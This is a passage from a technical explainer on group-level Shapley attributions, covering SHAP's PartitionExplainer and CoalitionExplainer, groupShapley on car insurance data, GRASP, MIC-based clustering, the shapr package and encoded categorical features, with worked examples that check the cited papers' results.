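- $T_2$ with its sibling present: $v(Q \cup T) - v(Q \cup T_1)$

Each contribution becomes a branch with half the weight of the branch it came from, because two siblings can only come in two orders. The explainer then splits each branch in the same way until it reaches single features. Rashid and colleagues, who give pseudo-code that they consider conceptually equivalent to PartitionExplainer, write the rule as a formula. For a feature $i$ in $T_1$, the credit is

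$$\Omega_i(Q, T) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q, T_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Omega_i(Q \cup T_2, T_1),$$

and for a single feature it is $\Omega_i(Q, \{i\}) = v(Q \cup \{i\}) - v(Q)$.

Suppose a smaller model used only income, occupants, population and longitude, with the same two pairs as in the table. The first split takes two runs, one with only the first pair present and one with only the second. The explainer then splits each pair twice, once with the other pair absent and once with it present, which takes eight more runs. Together with the empty and full inputs, these runs cover 12 of the 16 coalitions. The other four combine one feature from each pair, such as income and longitude without occupants and population, and are never evaluated. Income's credit is the plain average of its contributions in four contexts, whereas its flat Shapley value is a weighted average over eight.

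### Three interchangeable features

A binary tree cannot treat three features alike. In the earlier game where all three are necessary, each has a flat Shapley value of 1/3, but the tree has to join two of them first, say features 1 and 2.

Feature 3 and the pair then get 1/2 each, and the pair's half comes entirely from the branch in which feature 3 is present. When the explainer splits the pair in that branch, feature 1 adds 0 without feature 2 and 1 with it. Each contribution has a weight of 1/4, so feature 1 gets 1/4, and feature 2 gets the same.

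The explainer evaluates all eight coalitions in this case, so the difference from the flat values comes entirely from the weights. The flat Shapley value gives each feature's contribution a weight of 1/3 when the other two are present. The tree gives it a weight of 1/2 for feature 3 and 1/4 for features 1 and 2. If feature 1 or 2 were outside the first pair instead, it would get the 1/2. When three features are about equally correlated, a small change in the dataset can alter which two SHAP joins first, and therefore which feature gets twice as much credit as the others.

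The California tree has the same effect on location. Suppose the model adds 60,000 dollars to a district's predicted price only when income, latitude and longitude are all present. This is a three-way interaction dividend, which the tree splits equally at each level. The notebook also defines a tree by hand, in which latitude and longitude form one pair, income and population form another, and the two pairs together make up a group called "Area". The shares, in dollars, are:

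| | Income | Latitude | Longitude | Location in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat Shapley value | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Default tree | 15,000 | 30,000 | 15,000 | 45,000 |
| Hand-made tree | 30,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 |

Latitude's attribution is twice income's under the default tree and half income's under the hand-made one. The hand-made tree is easier to defend because it reflects a decision to treat location as one thing, whereas latitude's 30,000 dollars in the default tree result from the sign of a correlation.

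### How many runs it takes

For a balanced tree of depth $d$, Rashid and colleagues count the runs beyond the empty and full inputs with the recurrence $a(d) = 4a(d-1) + 2$, where $a(0) = 0$. The 2 stands for the two runs at the top split and the 4 for the branches that follow. A balanced tree over $n$ features has $n = 2^d$, so

$$a(d) = 2\,(1 + 4 + \dots + 4^{d-1}) = \frac{2(4^d - 1)}{3} = \frac{2(n^2 - 1)}{3}.$$

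The closed form in their appendix has $d-1$ where the recurrence gives $d$. Eight features in a balanced tree take 42 runs, and 1,024 features take 699,050.

The California tree is slightly lopsided and takes 50 runs, or 52 with the empty and full inputs, which is about a fifth of the 256 coalitions. The running times differ by a similar ratio. For 99 districts, SHAP's ExactExplainer took 10.06 seconds to compute flat values, while PartitionExplainer took 2.14 seconds with the tree already built. TreeExplainer, which uses the special algorithm for decision trees, computed the flat values in 0.35 seconds, so PartitionExplainer's speed matters mainly for models without such an algorithm.

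The documented quadratic runtime applies only to balanced trees. If each split removes a single feature, the tree is a chain, and the explainer needs $2^n - 2$ runs in addition to those for the empty and full inputs, the same number as evaluating every coalition. For eight features, that is 254 additional runs. Clustering by correlation doesn't ensure a balanced tree. SHAP's function for clustering by redundancy uses single linkage by default, which measures the distance between groups by their closest members and tends to produce chains.

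### When the budget runs out

By default, the explainer can run the model up to 500 times for each explanation, including the runs on the empty and full inputs. A balanced tree with 16 features needs 170 runs beyond those two, well within the limit, but one with 32 features needs 682, which exceeds it. In an older version of the source code, SHAP's *_partition.py*, the explainer multiplies the size of each branch's effect by the branch's weight and splits the branch with the largest result first. When it reaches the limit, it divides the credit of each unsplit group equally among the group's features. If rooms, bedrooms and latitude were still grouped together with 30,000 dollars of credit, each would get 10,000.

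This rule can hide features that cancel each other out. Suppose rooms add 20,000 dollars to a prediction and bedrooms subtract 20,000. Together they have no effect, so the explainer puts the pair at the back of the queue. If it never splits the pair, both features get zero. The California example is too small for this to happen under the default budget.

PartitionExplainer may have left some groups unsplit in another of Fulop's experiments, which explains predictions of who will win a match in the video game League of Legends. The data have 67 features, and even a balanced tree over 64 features would need 2,730 runs. Fulop found that PartitionExplainer returned many small scores, and attributes this to the binary tree, which spreads influence over many branches. If the experiment used the default budget, equal division within unsplit groups would also help explain the small scores.

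Analysts can also stop the explainer from splitting a group by giving it a negative distance in the clustering table, as Fulop describes. The explainer then shares the group's credit equally among its features. Keeping rooms and bedrooms together this way would reduce the California calculation from 50 runs to 34.

Equal division is one reason SHAP uses PartitionExplainer by default only for text and images. SHAP's *Partition explainer* argues that giving credit to a continuous stretch of text or patch of an image makes sense, but that sharing credit among columns of a table can be undesirable. For tables, the default is ExactExplainer or the sampling-based PermutationExplainer, depending on the number of features. Both can also follow a feature tree, and with an unlimited budget all three methods give the same answer.

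### A cheaper setting

The option `fixed_context` reduces the number of runs much further. At 0, the explainer follows only the branches in which the sibling is absent, and at 1 only those in which it is present. Either way, it splits each group once, so $n$ features take $2(n-1)$ runs whatever the shape of the tree. That is 14 runs instead of 50 for the California data, and 2,046 instead of 699,050 for a balanced tree with 1,024 features.

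In exchange, the explainer no longer works out which features are responsible for an interaction between siblings. The contributions of $T_1$ and $T_2$ leave out the interaction if each is measured without the other, and count it twice if each is measured with the other. The explainer corrects the total by adding or subtracting

$$v(Q \cup T) - v(Q \cup T_1) - v(Q \cup T_2) + v(Q),$$

and it spreads this correction equally over all the features in $T$, including any that have nothing to do with the interaction.

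Suppose the model has three features, with income and occupants as the first pair and latitude outside it. In one game $v$ is 1 only when all three are present, and in another it is 1 whenever income and latitude are present, so that occupants never matter. The code gives these results:

| Game | Setting | Income | Occupants | Latitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three needed | default | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
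| All three needed | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All three needed | 1 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| Income and latitude needed | default | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Income and latitude needed | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Income and latitude needed | 1 | 2/3 | −1/3 | 2/3 |

With `fixed_context` at 0, the explainer gives the same values for both games. These match the flat values when all three features are necessary, but only because equal division is correct in that game. In the other game, both fixed settings violate the dummy axiom by giving occupants a score of 1/3 or −1/3. The default setting avoids this as long as the budget does not run out.

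### Does the tree take care of correlations?

According to the documentation, PartitionExplainer gives a group of correlated features the credit it would have had as a single unit, so correlations are "accounted for" if the tree groups correlated features together. Here, "accounted for" means that the group's total doesn't depend on how the model behaves when masking breaks up the group.

If the explainer finishes the tree, the total credit for rooms and bedrooms depends only on runs in which both are present or both are absent. Other runs combine a district's actual number of rooms with another district's number of bedrooms, which may produce a house with more bedrooms than rooms. The model's output for such a house affects how the credit is split between the two features, but not their total.

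The guarantee doesn't cover correlations between groups. The tree determines which coalitions the explainer evaluates, but SHAP fills in the absent features from background rows without regard to the present ones, as in the marginal expectation. The default California tree separates latitude from longitude at the first split, so any run that keeps only one of them, including the first two, may place a district somewhere impossible, such as the point in the Pacific Ocean with the latitude of Los Angeles and the longitude of San Francisco. The model's predictions for such places affect the totals of both top-level groups. Under the hand-made tree, they would affect only how latitude and longitude divide the credit for location.

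Fulop expected that masking whole groups together would nevertheless keep inputs closer to real data, and tested this with an attack that Slack and colleagues published in 2020. The attack hides a biased model inside another model, which detects masked inputs and returns unbiased predictions for them. Fulop used a dataset on defendants in Broward County, Florida, and a model that relied entirely on race. KernelExplainer, SHAP's implementation of Kernel SHAP, did not reveal the bias. PartitionExplainer did, although it also gave large scores to other features, including random noise. Using a hand-made tree again exposed the bias and gave smaller scores to the unrelated features. This is encouraging, but Fulop warns that the test covers only one type of attack. An attacker who expects a tree could train the detector on inputs masked according to that tree.

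### Why the values often come out close

The documentation also states that PartitionExplainer returns the flat Shapley values for linear models. This is correct as long as the explainer works through the whole tree, since a linear model has no interactions under SHAP's masking. If it reaches its limit on model evaluations first, it divides a group's credit equally among the features, even when their coefficients are very different.

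The two methods agree for more models than the documentation claims. Every partition tree splits a two-feature dividend equally, so they also agree when a model's interactions involve at most two features, as in an XGBoost model with decision trees at most two levels deep. The California model uses XGBoost's default depth of six, so each of its decision trees can combine up to six features.

Even so, Fulop compared the two kinds of values for 100 California districts and found them close for most, and SHAP's developers report that the differences are generally not large for tabular data. According to the notebook, this is because the explainer measures each feature's contribution both with all other features absent and with all of them present, and these two contributions "bound the feature's attribution".

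For models with only pairwise interactions, this is nearly right. A feature contributes its own dividend when all others are absent, and its own dividend plus all its pairwise dividends when they are present. The average of these two contributions is exactly its Shapley value. With larger interactions, the two contributions are not bounds. In the earlier game where feature 1 or feature 2 could complete feature 3, feature 2 adds 0 on its own and 0 when both others are present. Yet its flat Shapley value is 0.167, and its nested Owen value is 0.25 under two of the three possible trees. The closeness in the California data therefore reflects this model, in which interactions among three or more features are probably small or largely cancel out, and other models may behave differently.

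### Owen values or Winter values?

Fulop prefers the name "Winter values" to the documentation's "Owen values". The distinction matters because Owen values use one level of groups, and the nested groups of Winter values can give different results. Suppose a dividend of 60,000 dollars requires income, occupants and population, which are all in the same top-level group. An Owen value based on the two top-level groups gives each feature 20,000 dollars. PartitionExplainer gives population 30,000 and the others 15,000 each, because income and occupants form a pair lower in the hierarchy.

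Rashid and colleagues also use SHAP's term, Owen values, and note that Owen's 1977 paper briefly sketches the nested version. Miroshnikov and colleagues use neither name in their general theory of nested partitions and speak of "recursive" values instead. SHAP's developers now write in the California notebook that recursive Owen values are sometimes called Winter values. Fulop's term is safer, because an analyst who compares PartitionExplainer with software for one-level Owen values could otherwise mistake the difference in results for an error.

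### CoalitionExplainer

Fulop also wrote a program for trees in which a group can split into more than two parts. SHAP added the program to the library as CoalitionExplainer in version 0.48.0, in June 2025, and corrected the way it builds trees in version 0.49.0 that October (*Release notes*, 2026). The latest full release is version 0.52.0, from May 2026. In the release candidate for version 0.53.0, the code that divides leftover credit has moved to C++.

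The analyst writes the tree as a nested list of named groups. At each level, CoalitionExplainer considers every combination of a group's siblings and applies the ordinary Shapley weights to them. Three interchangeable features can therefore be made siblings, so that each receives 1/3 of the credit. A group with $K$ parts has $2^K$ combinations, however, so a wide tree soon requires as much computation as the flat calculation.

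The notebook checks CoalitionExplainer against two other explainers. With all eight features as siblings, it reproduced ExactExplainer's flat values but took 24.81 seconds instead of 10.06. With the default binary tree, it reproduced PartitionExplainer's values but took 4.98 seconds instead of 2.14. Fulop explains that CoalitionExplainer lists all the coalitions in advance, which takes a lot of memory and prevents it from stopping early. PartitionExplainer remains the better choice for deep binary trees.

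For the California data, the hand-made tree is more sensible than the default tree and requires no more runs. It has the four features of the houses as siblings in one group and "Area" as the other group, and both trees need 52 coalitions. However, the notebook passes the hand-made tree to PartitionExplainer, which has no named parameter for it and takes its tree from the masking settings. The results labelled as non-binary therefore probably come from the default tree, and anyone who reuses the code should pass the hand-made tree to CoalitionExplainer.

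## Car insurance claims: groupShapley for correlated features

PartitionExplainer keeps related features together, but it fills in absent features as if they were independent of the present ones. groupShapley, which Jullum and colleagues proposed, computes one Shapley value per group and uses the conditional expectation, so absent groups take values that are plausible given the present ones.

### Three groups of customer data

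The main example uses data on 10,302 car insurance customers. A random forest of 500 decision trees predicts the probability that a customer has made a claim. In ten-fold cross-validation it reached an AUC of 0.815, which is the probability that the model scores a random customer with a claim above a random customer without one. Jullum and colleagues sort the features into three groups:

- Personal information: age, gender, education, job category, years in the job, income, value of the home, marital status, single parenthood, children at home, children who drive, distance to work, and whether the customer lives in a city.
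- Track record: claims in the past five years, points on the driving record, whether the customer lost their licence in the past seven years, and time as a customer.
- Car information: the car's value, age and type, and whether it is red.

The paper counts 23 features but lists only these 21, which is also the number in Jullum and colleagues' workshop slides (2021).

Three groups have only eight coalitions. If P, T and C stand for personal information, track record and car information, the value of the track record is

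$$\phi_T = \tfrac13\big[v(T) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac16\big[v(TP) - v(P)\big] + \tfrac16\big[v(TC) - v(C)\big] + \tfrac13\big[v(TPC) - v(PC)\big].$$

Here $v(\varnothing)$ is the average prediction, 0.273, and $v(P)$ is the average prediction for people whose personal information resembles the customer's. Jullum and colleagues estimate these averages with conditional inference trees, which can handle both numerical and categorical features. For each coalition, they fit a tree that predicts the absent features from the present ones. They then take the absent values from the training records that fall in the same leaf as the customer.

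This takes six trees, because the empty and full coalitions need none. With 21 separate features it would take 2,097,150. Grouping 50 features into 5 groups reduces the number of conditional distributions from about $10^{15}$ to 30.

One customer is a single mother of four, two of whom drive. She has an SUV, a 27-mile journey to work, one claim in the past five years and three points on her record. Her personal information raises her predicted probability more than the other two feature groups do. Another customer is a married doctor of 60 with a PhD, no children at home, a red sports car and three claims in the past five years. His personal information lowers the prediction, his track record raises it, and his car raises it somewhat.

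Jullum and colleagues find the mother's result unsurprising, given her journey to work and the two young drivers. But a group value can't show which of the 13 personal features matter. Another customer, a 50-year-old with a PhD and no children at home, drives 42 miles to work, yet all three of her groups lower the prediction. A long journey is therefore not enough for the personal group to raise the prediction, and the mother's high value may have more to do with her children or her income.

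Owen values would divide the credit among the 13 features, but they would require $v$ for 32,768 coalitions instead of eight. Splitting personal information into, say, family, work and home would make five groups and require only 32 coalitions. But it would also change the cooperative game, so the values of the three new groups need not add up to the old value for personal information.

### Grouping by type or by dependence

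The insurance example groups features by type rather than by dependence. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas prefer grouping by type because clustering can produce groups with no practical meaning (*Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, a shorter workshop version). They add that an analyst especially interested in a few features can leave those ungrouped.

Grouping features by type often leaves the groups strongly dependent on each other. The doctor's sports car, for example, is a clue to his income. Under the conditional expectation, car information may get credit for what the car reveals about its owner, even if the model makes little use of the car features.

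The workshop paper also applies groupShapley to genetic data from 127 people, 85 with an inflammatory bowel disease and 42 healthy. Biologists have sorted many genes into 50 "Hallmark" sets, each linked to a biological state or process. A penalised logistic regression on 6,965 genes kept 45, which belong to 23 sets. Jullum and colleagues still include all 4,834 genes in those sets when they estimate the conditional expectations, because an unused gene can carry information about a used one.

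Even 23 groups have more than eight million coalitions, so 5,000 were sampled. The p53 pathway was the gene set that most clearly separated healthy people from patients, and a meta-analysis also links it to ulcerative colitis. The Shapley values differed somewhat between Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis, although the model was never trained to distinguish them. The test set had only 27 people, so these results are at most suggestions for further research.

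In another example, a neural network uses a year of daily bank balances to predict whether a customer will default on a mortgage. The balances are grouped by quarter. For one customer, the steady fall in the balance over the third and fourth quarters raised the predicted risk of default more than the large swings in the first. The quarters have an obvious meaning, and Shapley values for 365 separate days would be hard to read.

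### When group and summed values agree

Jullum and colleagues prove that the group Shapley value equals the summed Shapley value under two conditions. The model must be additive across the groups,

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{G} f_i(x_{G_i}),$$

so that no term mixes features from different groups. The groups must also be independent of each other, although the features within a group may depend on each other in any way.

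Together, these conditions split the game into separate games, one for each group. A customer's track record would then reveal nothing about the car, and the model would not combine the two. A group adds the same amount whichever other groups are present, namely

$$\phi_{G_i} = f_i(x^*_{G_i}) - \mathbb{E}\big[f_i(X_{G_i})\big].$$

Similarly, a single feature's marginal contribution depends only on which members of its own group come before it. Deleting the other groups' features from a random order of all the features leaves the group's own features in random order. Each feature's flat Shapley value is therefore its Shapley value in the small game within its group. By the efficiency axiom, these values add up to the amount in the formula above.

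Additivity is enough under the marginal expectation, because masking one group does not affect the other groups' terms. Independence also matters under the conditional expectation, even for a linear model, as the earlier example with two income records and a savings balance showed.

Real data rarely meet both conditions, and the insurance data almost certainly don't. But the conditions are sufficient, not necessary, for the two values to be equal. By the dividend rule, the values can differ only if $v$ contains an interaction of at least three features, with unequal numbers from the groups involved.

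### The simulations

To see how far the two values diverge, Jullum and colleagues simulate ten normally distributed features with mean 0 and variance 1. Every pair has the same correlation, which they set to 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 or 0.9. They use two groupings: three groups, of four, four and two features, and five groups of two. For each of 100 test cases they compute the mean absolute deviation,

$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \big|\phi_{G_i} - \phi^{\text{sum}}_{G_i}\big|,$$

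after scaling every model so that its predictions have a standard deviation of 1.

They test six models. Three start from a weighted sum of the features, and three from a sum of their cosines, which is a simple generalised additive model. In each set, one model has no interactions, one has interactions between features in the same group, and one has interactions between features in different groups. The linear models use products such as $x_1x_5$ for their interactions. The additive models use

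$$h(a,b) = ab + ab^2 + a^2b.$$

For the linear models, the deviation grows with the correlation, and interactions across groups make no visible difference. The first two additive models behave similarly. In a further experiment, Jullum and colleagues fix the correlation within groups at 0.87 and vary only the correlation between groups. The deviation stays small when the correlation between groups is small. This fits the theorem, since the models in this experiment are additive across groups, and for such models dependence within a group does not itself cause a deviation.

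The deviation is larger with three groups than with five. Jullum and colleagues suggest that larger groups make the summed values more variable. The dividend rule offers another explanation. An interaction of three features can cause a difference only if exactly two of them share a group. Of the 120 possible triples of the ten features, 80 meet this condition with three groups and 40 with five.

### A gap that should not exist

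The third additive model has interactions across groups, and Jullum and colleagues report a large deviation for it even when all features are independent. This can't be right for the model as they describe it. With independent features, $\mathbb{E}[h(a,X_b)] = a$ and $\mathbb{E}[h(X_a,b)] = b$, because each feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The dividends of a single interaction are therefore $a$, $b$ and

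$$h(a,b) - a - b.$$

The cosines contribute only to single-feature dividends. No dividend involves three features, and both methods split a pair's dividend equally, so the deviation should be zero apart from random error.

Suppose, for example, that $x_1 = 1$ and $x_5 = 2$. Then $h = 8$, the single dividends are 1 and 2, and the pair's dividend is 5. Features 1 and 5 get 3.5 and 4.5 from the interaction, respectively. If we merge them with other features into separate groups, their groups still get the same amounts from this interaction, even though $h$ is non-linear.

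Random error plays some part, because Jullum and colleagues estimate each conditional expectation from 1,000 random samples. The predictions have a standard deviation of 1, so the typical error in $v(S)$ is at most about $1/\sqrt{1000}$, or 0.03. With three groups, a group value combines several of these estimates with weights of at most 1/3, which reduces the error to about 0.02 if the errors are independent. But the second additive model, which uses the same function $h$ within groups, shows no such gap despite similar noise.

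A mistake in the code or in the printed description of the model is more likely. That would also help explain why the deviation does not grow with the correlation, since a large error could hide a smaller effect. In the workshop version, Jullum and colleagues leave out the theorem and simulations and refer readers to the longer paper, so they neither repeat nor correct the result.

The general conclusion that models with interactions across groups often give different summed and group values is still true, but with independent features the interaction must involve at least three features. The product $x_1x_2x_5$ would have been an example. With features 1 and 2 in one group and 5 in another, the first group has a summed value of two-thirds of the product and a group value of half.

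### Is there a reason to prefer the sum?

Jullum and colleagues object that summed values take longer to compute. This objection is strong in their setting, where computing them would require fitting two million conditional inference trees, which is impractical for explaining a claims model. It is weaker under the marginal expectation, because the insurance model is a random forest and TreeSHAP can quickly compute exact flat values for it, which take almost no time to add up.

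The sum of a group's individual Shapley values also does not depend on how the analyst groups the other features. Suppose a dividend of 6 percentage points requires one feature from each of the three insurance groups. Each group gets 2 points under either method. If the analyst merges personal and car information, the group value of the track record rises to 3 points, while its summed value stays at 2. This is a good reason to use the sum when comparing the role of the track record across reports that group the other features differently.

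For the insurance data, group values are still the better choice. Personal information has 13 columns and the track record has 4, so summing the Shapley values of individual columns would give personal information a larger share of many joint effects merely because it has more columns.

### GRASP: averaging the members

Luo, Li and Cao (2026), in *GRASP*, average the members' values instead of adding them. Their aim is to select features for medical prediction, not to explain single predictions. They train an XGBoost model and calculate $\bar\phi_j$, the average absolute SHAP value of feature $j$ over the patients in a validation set. The score of a group $g$ is then

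$$s_g = \frac{1}{|g|}\sum_{j \in g} \bar\phi_j.$$

A logistic regression penalises each group's coefficients, with a lighter penalty for groups with high scores, and drops the groups whose coefficients shrink to zero.

This score averages over the features in a group, so it doesn't depend on the group's size. Ten nearly identical blood tests with 0.1 each get a group score of 0.1 and rank below a single feature with 0.2, although they add up to 1.0. Analysts often group near-duplicates to avoid this dilution. Two features that always cancel each other out also look important, because Luo and colleagues take absolute values before averaging. The score makes sense for deciding which columns are worth paying to collect, but it is a poor measure of how much a group contributes to a prediction.

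On data from NHANES, a large American health survey, GRASP kept 23 features on average to predict mortality. The standard method LASSO kept 44, and selection by SHAP value alone kept 43. XGBoost models trained on the three selections had similar accuracies: 0.897 for GRASP, 0.895 for LASSO and 0.886 for SHAP. GRASP's selections were also more stable, with a score of 0.593, compared with 0.382 for LASSO and 0.398 for SHAP.

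The SHAP scores may have contributed little to the improvement. Under the default setting, a group's penalty weight is roughly proportional to $e^{-s_g}$, where $s_g$ is the group's SHAP score. The features that GRASP selected had an average SHAP value of 0.101, and a group with that score gets a penalty only about 10% lower than a group with a score of zero. Luo and colleagues do not compare GRASP with a grouped penalty that ignores SHAP values, so the grouping itself could account for most of the improvement.

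### Clustering by mutual information

Miroshnikov and colleagues give a theoretical reason to group features by dependence. If the groups are independent of each other, marginal and conditional expectations produce the same group Shapley values for any model. When a coalition consists of whole groups, the absent features are independent of the present ones, so drawing them from the whole population is equivalent to drawing them only from matching cases.

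Summed values agree in this way only if the model is also additive across the groups. Miroshnikov and colleagues give the example $f = X_2X_3$, where every feature has mean 0, $X_1$ and $X_2$ form a group, and $X_3$ is independent of both. Suppose $X_2 = X_3 = 1$, and someone who knows only $X_1$ would expect $X_2$ to be 0.9. The values are:

| | $\{X_1, X_2\}$ | $X_3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Summed, marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 |
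| Summed, conditional | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Group, marginal or conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Under the conditional expectation, $X_1$ can substitute for $X_2$, which turns a pairwise interaction in the model into a three-way dividend of −0.9 in $v$. The sum of the pair's individual Shapley values includes two-thirds of this dividend, while the pair's group Shapley value includes half.

To find groups that are close to independent, Miroshnikov and colleagues use the maximal information coefficient (MIC), a measure of dependence that David Reshef and colleagues introduced. It lays a grid $G$ over the scatter plot of two features and calculates their mutual information $I$, which measures how much a point's column reveals about its row. It then divides by the logarithm of $\lVert G\rVert$, the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller, and takes the highest result over all grids:

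$$\mathrm{MIC}_*(X,Y) = \sup_G \frac{I(X,Y)|_G}{\log \lVert G \rVert}.$$

The result lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 only if the two features are independent. For clustering, the distance between two features is $1 - \mathrm{MIC}_*$, and the distance between two groups is the average distance between their members.

One test used seven simulated features in three groups. The first group contained a feature x and noisy versions of x², sin x and x/2. The second contained the two coordinates of points on a noisy circle, and the third contained a single feature independent of the others. At a distance threshold of 0.7, clustering by MIC recovered the three groups exactly. Clustering by absolute correlation at the same threshold joined only x and the noisy version of x/2, because the other relationships are not linear.

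However, MIC compares features only in pairs, and the theorem requires whole groups to be independent. If one feature records whether two fair coin tosses matched, it is independent of each toss separately but determined by the two together, so clustering by pairs would miss the dependence.

### Different models, similar group values

Miroshnikov and colleagues then test whether grouping makes marginal values more stable. They simulate data in which $X_1$ and $X_2$ are almost interchangeable, $X_3$ is independent of both, and the outcome is $3X_2X_3$ plus a little noise. They train an XGBoost model and a second gradient-boosting model on the same 25,000 cases. The XGBoost model doesn't use $X_1$, while the other model relies on it heavily.

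The two models' predictions have a root mean square difference of about 0.09, but their marginal values differ by 0.181 for $X_1$ and 0.186 for $X_2$. For the pair as a group, the difference is only 0.052. The paper gives a difference of 0.49 for the group value of $X_3$, but this is probably a misprint for 0.049, because the text describes both group differences as about half the difference between the models.

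In a second experiment, they train five XGBoost models on data with different amounts of noise in $X_1$ and $X_2$, and compare each model with the true function. The differences are:

| Noise parameter | 0 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions | 0.069 | 0.062 | 0.056 | 0.071 | 0.064 |
| Value of $X_1$ | 0.674 | 0.334 | 0.284 | 0.214 | 0.067 |
| Value of $X_2$ | 0.682 | 0.336 | 0.288 | 0.228 | 0.075 |
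| Group value of the pair | 0.038 | 0.032 | 0.029 | 0.044 | 0.027 |

Without noise, two features are indistinguishable to the model, which splits the credit between them, so their individual Shapley values are far from those of the true function. The group's Shapley value stays close to the true function's group value in every column.

The effect is weaker on real data. Miroshnikov and colleagues use records of credit card customers, some of whom defaulted on a payment, and keep 20 features after removing sex, marital status and age. A threshold of about 0.49 gives 12 groups. One contains six monthly bill amounts, three contain pairs of repayment records, and the other eight features each form their own group. Grouping reduces the number of coalitions from 1,048,576 to 4,096. The credit limit ranks above each of the six bill amounts but below them as a group.

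The paper also compares two models of these data with the features split into 15, 12, 10 and 6 groups. The models' Shapley values differ less for groups than for individual features. With six groups, the total difference in Shapley values is about the same as the difference between the models' predictions.

This stability is encouraging, but any grouping would produce some of it. If all features formed one group, its value would be the prediction minus the average prediction, so two models' group values would differ about as much as their predictions, whatever the dependence between the features. A comparison with random groups of the same sizes would show how much the clustering contributes. Coarser groups also carry less information, so an analyst who keeps merging groups until they are independent may end up with an explanation that is stable but too vague to use.

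### The shapr package

Analysts can compute group values with the R package shapr. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of shapr* lists group support as new in version 0.2.3. Norsk Regnesentral, the Norwegian research institute where Jullum works, released version 1.0.8 in January 2026. Its Python wrapper, shaprpy, reached version 0.4.3 the same month, according to the institute's *py changelog* (2026). The institute's *shapr 1.1.0.9001* is a later development build.

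The analyst passes a named list of features for each group to the `explain()` function in *shapr*. By default, the package uses every coalition if there are at most five groups (Jullum, Olsen and colleagues, 2025). With more groups, it samples coalitions in rounds, estimates the remaining uncertainty after each round, and stops when this is small compared with the spread of the Shapley values.

Besides using conditional inference trees, the package can estimate the conditional expectation by assuming a normal distribution, weighting the training records by their similarity to the case being explained, or training a neural network that fills in absent features for every coalition. It can also skip simulation and fit a regression that predicts the model's output from the present features alone.

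To help analysts choose a method, shapr reports the average squared difference between the model's predictions and the estimated $v(S)$. A lower figure indicates a better estimate of $v$, so analysts can use it to rank the methods, but it does not measure how far the best estimate is from the true $v$. Errors in $v$ for different coalitions may also cancel out in the Shapley values.

Another option, `independence`, gives the marginal expectation. Jullum, Olsen and colleagues advise against it for dependent features, but it is useful for checking a grouping. An analyst can compute Shapley values for the same groups once with `independence` and once with a conditional method. If the values are close, the choice of expectation matters little for that prediction. A large difference means the groups still depend on each other or the conditional estimates are poor.

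## Encoded categories, age bands and image patches: players fixed by the data format

In the insurance example, Jullum and colleagues chose the groups themselves. Often, though, a file format or preprocessing step determines the players before anyone thinks about explanations. One column of job types becomes several columns of zeros and ones, ages become age bands, and a photograph becomes a grid of patches.

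### One category in several columns

Most models need numeric inputs, so engineers turn a categorical feature into several columns. One-hot encoding creates a column for each category, and each row of data has a 1 in one of these columns and a 0 in the others. Dummy encoding drops one column, because the rest determine it. SHAP then gives each column its own value, and analysts usually add these values to get a score for the whole feature.

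Amoukou, Brunel and Salaün (2021) prove in *The Shapley Value of coalition of variables provides better explanations* that merging a category's encoded columns into one player gives the category and the other features the same values as in a model that reads the category directly. Every coalition then contains either all of the columns, which carry the same information as the category, or none of them, so $v$ is the same in both games. If the columns are separate players, some coalitions contain only part of that information, such as the fact that an applicant is not retired, and the sum of the columns' values depends on those coalitions too.

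Suppose the bank's model adds 12 percentage points of risk for people who are both self-employed and new customers, and this applicant is both. The three job types (self-employed, employee, retired) are equally common, half of all customers are new, and the two facts are independent. Under the conditional expectation, the rule adds 2 points on average, 6 if we know only the job, 4 if we know only that the customer is new, and 12 if we know both. As a single player, the job gets (4 + 8)/2 = 6 points. The encodings give different totals:

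| How the data store the job | Job in total | New customer |
|---|---|---|
| One player | 6 | 4 |
| Three columns | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| Two columns, "retired" dropped | 5.83 | 4.17 |
| Two columns, "self-employed" dropped | 6.33 | 3.67 |

The predictions are the same in every row, but the total credit for the job depends on which column the engineer dropped. If there is a "self-employed" column, it alone is enough to identify the applicant's job, and the other columns are partly substitutes for it. If that column is missing, both remaining columns are needed to show that the applicant is neither an employee nor retired, so they are complements. As in the three-feature games, merging raises the credit of substitutes and lowers the credit of complements.

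With the marginal expectation, masking the columns separately can produce a person with two jobs or none, and the model's output for such a person is arbitrary. If the category is one player, masking replaces one real job with another.

Amoukou and colleagues compared two ways to value an encoded category: summing the Shapley values of its columns and treating the columns as a single player. They first used a simulated model in which a category with three levels determines the coefficients of three continuous features. For one observation, the sign of the category's value changed with the encoding. Over 100 observations, the gap between the sum and the single-player value was often large and hard to predict. They also trained a random forest on census data with four categorical features (marital status, type of employer, race and education). The two methods ranked the features differently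 for 10% of 5,000 people. For one person, education looked important by the sum but unimportant as a single player.

They call the sum "false", which is too strong for groups in general but fair here, because the columns together store only one fact. The sum is still useful. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, add up one-hot values because separate ones are confusing. For example, a non-smoker may get credit both for "smoker = no" being 1 and for "smoker = yes" being 0. Adding is also quick if the analyst already has the flat values.

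An analyst who wants the single-player value can declare the columns a group in groupShapley or CoalitionExplainer. Another solution is to put the encoding inside the model's pipeline, as Patel (2026) does with census data in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*. The explainer then handles 12 features, while the random forest receives 106 columns. The background rows must be real people, because averaged rows would contain fractional category codes, which the encoder would turn into people with no occupation.

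### Age bands and merged categories

Age can remain a single player after it is recoded into bands, provided each band is represented by one age. Masking it has a different effect, however, because people aged 30 and 45 may now have the same recorded age, so replacing one's age with the other's changes nothing.

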